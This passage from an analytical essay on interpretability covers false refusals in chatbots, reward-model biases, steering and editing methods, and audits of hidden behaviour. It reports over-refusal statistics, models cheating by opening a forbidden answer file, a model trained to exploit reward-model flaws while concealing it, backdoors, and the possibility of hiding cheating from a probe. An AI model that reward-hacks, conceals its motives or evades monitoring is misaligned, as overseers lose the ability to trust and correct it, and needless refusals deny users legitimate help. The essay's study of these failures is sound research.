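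3. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far simpler model should have been enough in the first place.
4. Any explanation we can grasp must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out unusual cases, where a model is often most dangerous.

A model's size matters less than it seems if we only want to trace one verdict. Llama's tendency to follow "an" with a vowel, for example, depends largely on six neurons. To argue that size makes a moral verdict hard to trace, one would have to show that moral verdicts draw on much more of the model than grammar does. This may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the model's size.

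An explanation also may not have to fit in a paragraph. A catalogue with 20 words about each pole of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would be about 18 million words long. Nobody could keep it all in mind, but people could look things up in it, as lawyers do with a country's laws. The catalogue would be useful if we also had a reliable way to find the entries that matter for a given prompt, which is the task of tracing.

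The last two steps are stronger, and Goel and colleagues' tiny model provides a test of them. Their table of moral weights, with one number for each type of character, is an explanation anyone can grasp. It predicts the choices of a model with 104,000 parameters 92.1 per cent of the time, so a short explanation can capture a surprising amount, but it still gets about one dilemma in 13 wrong. If a table fails that often for a model that only compares two lists of characters, we should expect a paragraph about a chatbot to fail to predict its responses to many unusual requests.

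Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of Chinchilla, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying it and found a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task. These components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The researchers had learned something about how Chinchilla handled the original format, but their explanation did not fully cover even a slightly different one.

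Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, as with the harm directions discussed earlier. Their objection about unusual cases applies to these patterns too. A harm direction in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so it leaves out much more than a catalogue of neurons does, though it may be more useful for some purposes.

So this is a good argument against a short, complete account of all verdicts. It doesn't rule out a long one, but somebody would have to check it, and we can't test it on every possible prompt. If it correctly predicted the verdicts on 1,000 random requests, we could be 95 per cent confident that it fails on no more than about 0.3 per cent of such requests. For a chatbot that receives a million requests a day, this would still allow up to about 3,000 wrong predictions daily. Someone who wanted to exploit the chatbot could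 search for the requests where the account fails instead of choosing requests at random.

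## When an association becomes an exploitable bug

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process has made a mistake. If the word "kill" is responsible, anyone can cause the same mistake by adding that word to another harmless message. Suppose a company uses the chatbot to summarise customer emails. The chatbot might refuse to summarise a customer's complaint that a faulty charger killed her phone, and an employee who wanted to hide a complaint from his managers could add the word to it on purpose.

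We call such a failure an *exploitable bug* if it meets four conditions:

1. The verdict departs from a standard that somebody has stated.
2. A particular association in the model explains the departure.
3. The explanation correctly predicts failures on new prompts.
4. Someone can trigger the failure at will.

The standard may be a developer's policy, an operator's instructions or the rules of arithmetic. A trigger that works on half of attempts still counts as working "at will", because it is useful to someone who can try again. The four invented cases below test the definition.

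| Case | Departs from the standard | An association explains it | Predicts new failures | Someone can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses a harmless question once in a thousand attempts | Yes | No | No | No |
| A program gives essays lower marks under some surnames, which the school's database supplies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same program, but students type in their own names | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
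| A chatbot won't write cigarette adverts, as its developer's policy requires | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The occasional refusal is a random error. Someone could produce it by asking a few thousand times, but couldn't predict which request the model would refuse.

The essay-marking program has the same bias whether the database or the student supplies the name. But students can exploit it only if they type in their own names, because they can then choose a surname that gets higher marks. So we can't tell from the model alone whether a bias is exploitable. The bias may well do more harm when the database supplies the name, because the students who lose marks can do nothing about it.

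A bias can also be too small to exploit. If a surname changes the mark by 0.1 points on average, and the program's marks for the same essay vary by 5 points, the bias will show up over many thousands of essays but won't help anyone who submits just one.

The refusal to write cigarette adverts meets every condition except the first. Someone who finds the policy paternalistic disagrees with the developer, but the model is working as intended. Without the first condition, every rule that a model follows reliably would count as a bug.

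In real cases, the second condition is often hard to establish. For example, Sarvam-30B's uneven refusals across languages depart from any sensible standard, but it is unclear whether they result from weaker detection of harm or from a later step.

### Questions that sound dangerous

By XSTest's standard, a well-calibrated model should answer all 250 of its safe questions. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues tried them on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. With its original system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation), the model fully refused 38 per cent of the questions and partly refused another 21.6 per cent. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14 per cent and partly refused 15.6 per cent. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 per cent.

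Llama 2's parameters were the same in both tests, so an association stored in them can't fully explain the different results. Something about the system prompt made the model much more likely to act on that association.

"Lexical overfitting", the explanation that Röttger and colleagues proposed, also doesn't reliably predict which questions a model will refuse. Without its system prompt, Llama 2 explained how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft but refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers. If alarming words caused the refusals, "weapon" should have been more likely to cause one than "beat". Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals, 13 were to questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Lexical overfitting can explain any refusal afterwards by blaming a word or phrase in the question, such as "social security number"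 for GPT-4 or "kill" for Llama, so it predicts little.

We can't settle this with XSTest's unsafe questions, because they keep the suspect word and change the rest. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita found that a single alarming word raises the refusal rate in eight open models, which is closer to the evidence we need.

*RefusalBench* (2026) has more recent figures, for prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the benign prompts in their baseline wording 91.7 per cent of the time, or in 55 of 60 trials (12 prompts, each tried five times). Refusing 11 of the 12 prompts every time would give the same figure, which suggests a stable pattern rather than random error. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused at most 0.6 per cent of all prompts, including the borderline ones.

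The benchmark labels these prompts benign, so Claude's refusals are mistakes by its standard. But if Anthropic has decided that Claude should avoid this kind of research as a precaution, the refusals may be intended. We also can't tell from the figure whether false refusals have become more common since 2023, because XSTest contains hardly any biology.

Nova Pro is a better candidate for a failure that someone can trigger. Under one of four alternative framings, its refusal rate rose from 0.6 to 86.7 per cent, or 156 refusals in 180 attempts. Sixty of those attempts used benign prompts, so even if the model refused all the other 120, it must have refused at least 36 benign ones. Unless the framing itself gave the model a good reason to refuse, anyone could use it to block harmless requests. We can't tell from the refusal rates which association is responsible.

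### The prompt about hugging

The post *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* studies false refusals by looking inside the model. It tests the post-trained version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on three harmless prompts that the researchers expected to be close to the border of refusal, including "Develop a strategy for hugging a person".

They first measured how far the model's activations at layer 15 lie along a direction that goes with refusing. They then calculated the gradient g at layer 5, which is the change there that would increase this reading fastest. Finally, they compared g with the direction d of each feature in a sparse autoencoder:

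score of a feature = sum of g · d over all the tokens in the prompt

Features for sexual content, sexual violence and domination were among the highest scoring for the hugging prompt, while features for social gestures, farewells and greetings scored lowest. When the researchers added the sexual content feature at its maximum strength, Gemma refused on the grounds that it couldn't generate sexually explicit content. Adding a feature for infectious disease had a similar effect on a question about a laboratory experiment, as did adding a feature for scams on a question about getting a client to pay. Randomly chosen features changed the refusal reading much less.

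Without the intervention, Gemma answered all three prompts and gave sensible advice on hugging, so this result doesn't show that the model refuses to discuss hugs because it associates them with sex. The score leaves out the feature's activation, so it identifies what *would* make the model refuse, whether or not the sexual content feature is active on the prompt. At maximum strength, the feature may cause later layers to process the prompt as a request for pornography, which the model could be right to refuse.

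So this explanation hasn't yet revealed a bug, but it does lead to a prediction. If some harmless prompts, such as a teacher's questions about a sex education lesson, strongly activate the sexual content feature by themselves, Gemma should refuse some of them. If it did refuse them, tracing would have found the failure before anyone saw it. The researchers suggest working back from puzzling features to harmless prompts that a model might refuse, but they didn't try it.

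The wording of the refusals is weaker evidence than it looks because, as a reader of the post points out, a model may decide to refuse first and make up a justification later. A feature for sexual content could make the justification mention sex even if the feature had little to do with the decision. The measured effect on the refusal reading is better evidence, but it comes from three handpicked prompts and a layer that the researchers admit they chose arbitrarily.

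Knowledge of how a model comes to refuse is also useful to people who want to stop it refusing.

### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

The same questions arise for an error unrelated to values. In 2024, several chatbots said that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. Transluce's tool Monitor, which groups a model's active neurons by their descriptions, found neurons for dates and Bible verses active on this question. An appealing explanation is that the model treated the numbers as dates or verses, since 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When Transluce switched these neurons off, the model gave the right answer.

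In a comment on the announcement *Introducing Transluce*, a reader describes using Monitor on a similar mistake, where Llama's output said there were no r's in "berry". The reader found active neurons for currencies and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama's answer changed to two.

Both corrections are less impressive than they sound, because the people making them already knew the right answer. Asking which of two different numbers is larger allows only two answers, so if the model gives the wrong one, any disturbance that changes its answer will correct it. We would also want to know how the corrections affect comparisons that the model used to get right.

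A better test is to look for errors that this explanation predicts and other explanations don't. If dates and verses are responsible, the model should be less likely to say that 9.79 is larger than 9.8, because there is no 79 September and no verse 9:79. If the model treats the digits after the point as a whole number, as people do with software versions, it should get this pair wrong too, since 79 is more than 8. With a few hundred pairs like these, we could tell the explanations apart without examining the model's internals again.

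This failure easily meets the first condition, because arithmetic determines the correct answer, and the fourth, because anyone can ask the question. Whether it meets the other two depends on the results of tests like this one. People had already noticed the mistake in ordinary conversations, and Monitor only provided a possible explanation.

### Words that reward models like

A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers, a common method assumes that

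probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

An answer with a reward one point higher than another's should win about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that get high rewards, so the reward model's associations can become the chatbot's.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 in those built on Gemma.

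"LOVE" scored highest in a small Gemma-based model, and "freedom" scored highest in a Llama-based one from the same developer. The lowest scores are more worrying. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" scored second lowest in the vocabulary, below "jihadists" and above only a fragment of computer code. "Blacks" scored near the bottom in the Gemma-based model.

Most nouns for people are poor answers to this question, and "pathologist" also scored poorly in the Gemma-based model. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the scores with human choices from a website where visitors decide which of two Wikipedia topics to rank higher. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 topics, while the average rank from the reward models was 6,591. The visitors were not a representative sample and answered a slightly different question, but neither difference is likely to explain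 such a large gap.

The reward models agreed only moderately with people in general. The average rank correlation was 0.29, so a model and the visitors ordered about 65 of every 100 pairs of topics the same way. Two reward models typically agreed on about 78 of every 100 pairs. Developers who treat reward models as interchangeable may therefore be choosing between quite different sets of preferences.

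When Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers with very low rewards, the word "Jews" turned up among the answers for both the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever. This suggests that the model penalises any mention of the group, rather than associating it with something bad. A model that considered the group bad should have given its name a high reward as an answer to the second question. Christian and colleagues think this happened because the names of minorities appear disproportionately in the answers that people rejected as unsafe. This explanation is plausible and closely resembles lexical overfitting, but it is hard to check because the training data is poorly documented.

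They also found that common words tended to get higher rewards. After they accounted for how positive or negative each word is, the effect remained in two of the ten models for the "best" thing ever, five for the "greatest" and eight for the "worst". This small bias has no obvious connection to anybody's values. It may come from the language model underlying each reward model, since language models learn which words are common.

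### Values from before the reward training

The difference between "love" and "freedom" also seems to come from the underlying language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, using lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while Gemma-based models did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever, as expected if the models differ in what they value. The difference is only relative, however, because even the Llama-based models had more words about relationships than about achievement among their ten highest-scoring tokens (3.67 against 2.33 on average).

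The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models give to these words. To look at the whole vocabulary, they needed a way to compare two language models. Subtracting the logarithms of the probabilities puts too much weight on words that neither model would ever use. Suppose one model gives "freedom" a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.5, while a scrap of code goes from a billionth to a millionth. The difference in logarithms is 1.6 for "freedom" and 6.9 for the code. They therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

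score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

"Freedom" now scores 0.48 and the code scores almost nothing. In a test on a version of Gemma trained to favour ten words connected with authority, this score recovered the ten words better than the alternatives did. In all 21 comparisons between a Llama and a Gemma model, "Freedom" leaned further towards Llama than "Love" did.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. The gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers. Two models from another team still had a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

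This is good evidence about where the preference comes from, but it doesn't trace a pathway. As the researchers note, somebody would have to look inside the models to find out how the preference survives. It also isn't clearly a bug, because nobody has stated that a reward model should prefer love to freedom. Even if we say that a reward model should reflect its training data, two models with different preferences may fit the same data equally well, because people comparing chatbot answers rarely have to choose between love and freedom.

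### How training exploits a reward

A chatbot doesn't have to know about a flaw in its reward model to exploit it. In the standard theory, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(β × reward)

A larger β lets the chatbot move further from its original behaviour. Suppose 10 per cent of its answers contain some quirk that adds one point to the reward without making the answers any better. Training raises the share of answers with the quirk to 23 per cent if β = 1, and to 69 per cent if β = 3. Nobody has to trigger this flaw on purpose, because training makes any answer with a higher reward more likely.

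By the same formula, some alarming scores are probably harmless. A chatbot would almost never answer "homosexuals" when someone asks for the greatest thing ever, so a very low reward for that answer changes almost nothing. A similar penalty would do damage in longer answers where the word belongs, such as an account of the laws once used to prosecute gay people, because the chatbot might learn to avoid the subject. Christian and colleagues regard this as a risk, but leave open how much of the bias would reach a trained chatbot.

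A sillier association did reach the public in ChatGPT, whose mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that one reward signal had scored answers with creature words higher than similar answers without them. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

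The habit then spread to other personalities. According to OpenAI, later training can reinforce a rewarded habit, particularly if developers reuse the chatbot's answers as training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company removed the reward signal and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees noticed its goblin habit as soon as they began testing it.

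The case fits the definition well. The goblins were unwanted, the reward signal explains them, and a user could get more of them by choosing the Nerdy personality. The explanation also implies that a model trained on the same data should have the habit even without that personality, and GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI learned all of this from outputs and scores, without needing to know which neurons represented goblins.

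### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* started with an explanation of a GPT-2 circuit and used it to find a failure. The circuit detects which name occurs twice. Adding a sentence that repeated the other name made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name on 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent.

The circuit clearly predicts new failures, but it doesn't predict which sentences will cause them. The trick cut the right name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.55 to 1.23 logits, and it would still fail about three times out of four.

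The explanation greatly reduces the number of prompts needed to find a mistake. Someone testing ordinary prompts at random would need about 427 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake, but with the extra sentence, 12 would be enough. However, a computer can run 427 short prompts through GPT-2 in very little time, whereas finding the circuit took a team of researchers a great deal of work.

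Ordinary mistakes may also be more common than the 0.7 per cent figure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 completes 79.7 per cent of such sentences correctly. The two figures could both be right if the second comes from a stricter test. *Interpretability in the Wild* counts a mistake only when GPT-2 gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, whereas a stricter test would also count completions that use some other word. Under that test, someone with no knowledge of the circuit would find about 20 failures in a hundred prompts.

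Plain testing also found most of the other failures first. Röttger and colleagues wrote their questions by hand, and Christian and colleagues only had to look at scores. Without looking inside the model, the researchers could see that Claude's accuracy on multiple-choice questions collapsed after harmful text, but they needed tracing to find the "refuse and redirect" feature that helped explain why.

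Tracing is more useful when failures are too rare for plain testing. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, we would need to try about three million random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. We could use an accurate explanation to choose which prompts to try. The exhaustive method that worked well on reward models also soon becomes impossible as answers get longer, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows more than 65 billion two-token answers.

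## Whether a traced path gives reliable control or warning

Suppose we trace a chatbot's refusal to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" to a feature for harm that is active at "process". We could switch the feature off so that the chatbot answers, or monitor it to warn the developer when a false refusal is likely. Either way, we would be using the feature as a *handle*, a place inside the model where we can intervene for reliable control or read for reliable warning.

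A handle for control has to pass four tests:

1. It has the intended effect. With the feature off, the chatbot answers the Python question.
2. It spares unrelated behaviour. The chatbot still refuses to help kill a person, and its advice on Python is as good as before.
3. It holds on new inputs. The chatbot also answers "How do I kill the lights?", which we never used when looking for the feature.
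4. It survives further training. Switching off the feature still works after the developer's next update.

A traced path used to warn of false refusals has to pass similar tests. Readings from it should be high before a false refusal and low otherwise, both on new requests and in the updated model.

The first test is easy to pass on its own, since an edit that stops a chatbot from refusing any request will also stop it from refusing the Python question. Steering along the moral foundations passed it in most models, though sometimes barely. The swap that removed the Knobe effect did worse on the second test, because it also undid much of what post-training had changed.

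### Editing where the judgement is made

Once we have found where a model makes a judgement, that seems the obvious place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They located each fact by activation patching, adding noise to the subject of a sentence to create the changed run. They then edited the MLP weights at various layers to replace the fact with a false one.

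How well an edit worked at a given layer had almost no relation to how large an effect restoring that layer's activations had, though edits should have worked best where that effect was largest. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than where tracing had located that particular fact. The experiments also included other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. Tracing helped to predict success for one of these, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

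This makes sense if an edit can override a fact without changing the place it came from, because a successful edit then wouldn't show where that place is. More recent work by Shone and Dunlap suggests how this could happen. They moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. They also found that models recall facts through several paths. A correction could therefore work in many layers, wherever the fact came from.

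The location of an edit may still matter for its side effects. In the three-node example, "kill" activated a harm feature, and the verdict on the Python question was +2, a refusal. We can fix this by using the traced path and cutting the arrow from "kill" to the harm feature, or by subtracting 3 from every verdict. Both give a verdict of −1, so the chatbot helps. Now suppose someone asks it to forge a prescription, and other features produce a verdict of +2. Cutting the arrow doesn't affect this refusal, but subtracting 3 lowers the verdict to −1, so the chatbot helps with the forgery.

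### Four attempts at control

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used tracing to remove a bias. The researchers trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On biographies where gender and profession were unrelated, it was right only about 60% of the time.

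The researchers traced which sparse autoencoder features influenced the classifier, judged which of them concerned gender, and switched those off. This method, called SHIFT, raised accuracy to nearly 90%. Switching off random features made almost no difference.

SHIFT is a good example of what tracing can add. Gender and profession always matched in the training data, so no test on those data could have shown which one the classifier was using. But a developer who had enough biographies of male nurses and female professors could train on them instead. A classifier with only two possible answers also has little unrelated behaviour to damage.

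Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, tried to control which ethical framework a language model uses. Their method, Convergent-Divergent Routing, looks for places where the model's pathways for different frameworks meet and then separate. It blocks the branches for the unwanted frameworks there and leaves the earlier computation unchanged. Blocking alone increased reasoning in the chosen framework.

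For finer control, Yuan and colleagues extracted a pair of directions at each branch point that distinguish utilitarian from deontological reasoning. They then made the smallest change to the residual stream that gives the projections onto both directions the desired values. If u and d are the two directions, each of length one, and c is their cosine, the change is au + bd, where

a + bc = desired change in the projection onto u

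ac + b = desired change in the projection onto d

Suppose c is 0.5, and we want to raise the utilitarian projection by 1 without changing the deontological one. Adding u alone would raise the deontological projection by 0.5. The equations give a = 4/3 and b = −2/3, so we have to subtract some of d to cancel the side effect.

In experiments on real-life moral dilemmas, the method reliably matched the requested balance and did better than other recent methods. It largely preserved the model's general abilities, though it may have done them some damage. This is the most direct evidence here that locating a pathway can help to control a moral judgement.

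Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, used pairs of prompts such as "Lying to save lives is morally…" and "Lying to save face is morally…". For each pair, they took the difference between the two prompts' MLP outputs at the last token as a direction, and steered the post-trained Llama 3 8B along it in ten layers at once. They then measured how much the steering changed the logit difference between a permissive word such as "acceptable" and a restrictive one such as "wrong".

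The study's best feature is its use of neutral prompts, such as "The weather today is…", to decide how large a change must be to count. Liga and Yu applied the same method to these prompts and set the threshold so that 95 per cent of the changes fell below it. At the best steering strength, 57 of 284 moral prompts (20.1 per cent) showed a change above the threshold in the expected direction.

That threshold was only 0.078 logits. If a model gives two words equal chances, a change of that much moves them to about 52 and 48 per cent, so a "success" could make almost no difference to the answer. The tests on neutral prompts also used strengths only up to 1.0, while the best result came at 1.2. At 1.0, the success rate was 3.5 per cent, which is no better than we should expect on neutral prompts.

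The small effects are unsurprising because, by the paper's formula, the push was at most 0.6 per cent of the activation's length in each layer, whereas Yu and colleagues steered at up to 20 per cent.

Liga and Yu report much more impressive results from changing only a few "neurons" in two late layers. Changing five of them shifted the verdict on every prompt, and reversing the change shifted it back. I don't think this shows that moral judgements depend on a handful of neurons, for several reasons:

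- The formulas select coordinates of the MLP layer's output, where the contributions of its neurons have already mixed. These aren't neurons in the sense we have been using.
- Liga and Yu tried each coordinate on the prompt first and reversed its sign if it moved the margin the wrong way. This makes a shift in the right direction much easier to get.
- They halved the threshold for this test. If the scale in the two formulas is the same, they also made the push in each layer about seven times as large.

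They acknowledge that they still need to compare their results with random directions, and that they chose the best strength on the same prompts they used to report its success.

The evidence that steering left other behaviour unchanged is also weaker than it looks. All 852 short answers to neutral prompts stayed the same, but these were the model's most probable words, which a small change in the logits would rarely alter. Liga and Yu's test for side effects was therefore less sensitive than their test for the intended effect.

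Finetuning a chatbot on a new task can weaken its refusals, even if nobody intends this. In the final attempt, *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Li and Kim looked for the parts of a model that matter most for safety and froze them during finetuning. With about 7.5 per cent of its components frozen, the model could learn new tasks and keep its safety behaviour. This only works if whoever trains the model cooperates, because anyone who has the parameters can unfreeze them.

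| Method | Intended effect | Spares the rest | Holds on new inputs | Survives further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | Large | Yes, but the classifier has only one task | Yes, without the gender pattern | Unknown for the language model |
| Convergent-Divergent Routing | Yes | Largely | Promising, on real-life dilemmas | Unknown |
| Liga and Yu's steering | Very small | Only a coarse test | No separate test | Not tested |
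| Freezing safety-critical parts | Yes | Yes, the model can still learn new tasks | Unclear | Yes, while the parts stay frozen |

### When simpler methods work better

A method can have the intended effect and still not be worth the trouble. If we want a chatbot to answer more questions about software, we could instead write "Remember that 'kill' is an ordinary command" in its system prompt. Changing the system prompt had a large effect on Llama 2's false refusals.

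Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison systematically in *AxBench*. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, bring a given concept into their answers. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The three ratings were combined using the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

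If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't do well by filling a nonsensical answer with the right concept. Prompting did best, followed by finetuning, and sparse autoencoders couldn't compete with either. Sparse autoencoders also did badly at detecting concepts, and simple methods such as the difference in means worked better.

AxBench is strong evidence against using a sparse autoencoder to do what a sentence in the prompt could do. It doesn't rule out the use in SHIFT, where the difficulty was finding which cue the classifier had learned, and it doesn't count against every internal method. In newer work, Shone and Dunlap used the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream as a steering direction. The neurons they chose steered open models about as well as trained methods did, and the method required no autoencoder training or labelled examples.

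Choosing the right component is still difficult. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when the researchers steered against it. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", for example, three features looked like they might represent blue. A random pick from one of these groups would be right between a fifth and a third of the time.

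A direction that gives a good warning may also be useless for control. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Anthropic had earlier described a simple probe, built from six questions, for catching models with backdoors. Harabor and colleagues steered along a direction built from the same questions, which worked no better than steering along random directions.

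A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone worried about a hidden backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. We should therefore be cautious about claims that an edit hasn't harmed a model's general abilities when the only evidence is a score on such tests.

### Neurons as warnings

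Warning seems easier than control because we only have to read the model. Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could detect harmful text without labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using automated descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words their outputs promoted.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is therefore the better choice for a familiar kind of harm, if the developer has labelled examples. An older post on the Transformer Circuits Thread similarly found some advantages in using features to detect text about biological weapons, but recommends a classifier trained on raw activations if accuracy matters most. Neurons are more promising for a new kind of harm, when nobody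 has collected examples yet.

A weaker detector can still be useful when combined with a better one. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier catches 90 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, so it raises about 10,000 false alarms. A neuron catches only 80 and wrongly flags 2 per cent. If their errors are independent, raising an alarm only when both flag a request would catch 72 of the dangerous ones, with about 200 false alarms. More than a quarter of the alarms would then be correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the classifier alone.

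The two detectors must be independent. If both respond to the word "kill", they will flag many of the same harmless questions about software, and the second will add little.

A warning also has to keep working after further training, which can destroy it. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that Goodfire included probe signals in the training reward. In one example, models solving maths puzzles had access to an answer file they were told not to open. After ordinary training, they opened it almost every time. According to Goodfire, penalising the internal signal for cheating sharply reduced cheating.

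A model could also get the same reward by continuing to cheat while representing the cheating in a form the probe can't read. In the maths example, researchers can detect this by checking whether the model opened the file. A hidden motive that rarely affects behaviour would be much harder to detect. Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones.

Shone and Dunlap have more encouraging results on finetuning. They took models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave and compared their neurons with those of the original versions. Some of the models had backdoors, some had learned bad behaviour on a narrow task and then shown it elsewhere, and some had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already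 had. If this holds more generally, a description of a neuron could remain useful after an update, even if the model uses the neuron more or less.

### Knowledge that seems to have gone

The same study also looked at *unlearning*, which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge without damaging its other abilities. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 public versions of models that had undergone unlearning on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance, as their developers wanted.

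Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. These models had apparently kept the knowledge but stopped using it to choose an option.

The original model may have got some of these multiple-choice questions right by guessing from their wording, as people sometimes can, so this measure should be interpreted with caution. An otherwise similar model that had never seen the material would be a useful comparison.

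The internal evidence makes hidden knowledge more plausible. The unlearning methods with the best scores worked much like a backdoor, making certain neurons 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity but leaving them weak on other text. The extra activity disrupted how the model calculated the answer. Other methods seemed to let the model calculate the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end, which also harmed performance on unrelated text more. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect.

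A developer who trains a chatbot to stop refusing the Python question could run into the same problem. The association between "kill" and harm might remain, with a later step suppressing the refusal for familiar programming questions. The false refusal could then return when a user words the question differently. Examining the neurons might reveal the remaining association before a user gets a false refusal.

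Infobae notes that the study didn't test whether the 14 models could help with a cyberattack. The study does show that a low score is poor evidence that a model has forgotten something, and the neurons help explain why.

### Auditing a model for a hidden motive

Natural language autoencoders, the pairs of models that turn an activation into words and back, can provide a warning without a researcher having to decide in advance which concept to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on the model mentioned earlier that recommends adding chocolate to soup because reward models supposedly like it.

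The model was trained on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, then trained further to exploit 47 of them while concealing that it was doing so. An AI agent investigating the model succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited these documented flaws; finding a habit alone, such as a preference for chocolate, did not count.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports a 12 per cent success rate for agents that had the natural language autoencoder but no access to the model's training data. Agents that could only talk to the model, or that used a sparse autoencoder, almost never succeeded. In a typical success, the agent got the model to suggest chocolate in a recipe, and the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations then mentioned "known reward model biases" or something similar. The autoencoder's training text hadn't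 included the invented documents, so it wasn't simply repeating them. But it had started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on them.

If each attempt has a 12 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 per cent. But the investigator would also have around nine failed reports and need a way to recognise the right one, so the method is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for settling them.

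Two details make me less confident that it would work as well on an unfamiliar model. First, the researchers read a layer just before the middle, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model flaws. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not the reward models behind them, and an investigator who didn't know what to look for could easily have chosen that later layer. Second, agents that could search the model's pretraining text did well without the autoencoder, often finding the invented documents almost immediately.

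The descriptions can also get details wrong. According to The Decoder, claims about general topics were accurate about 64 per cent of the time, and specific quotations or numbers only 24 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more when they recur over several tokens, because repeated claims were more often true.

Using the descriptions this way helped researchers find the cause of a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the prompt's only obvious clue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and later found such examples.

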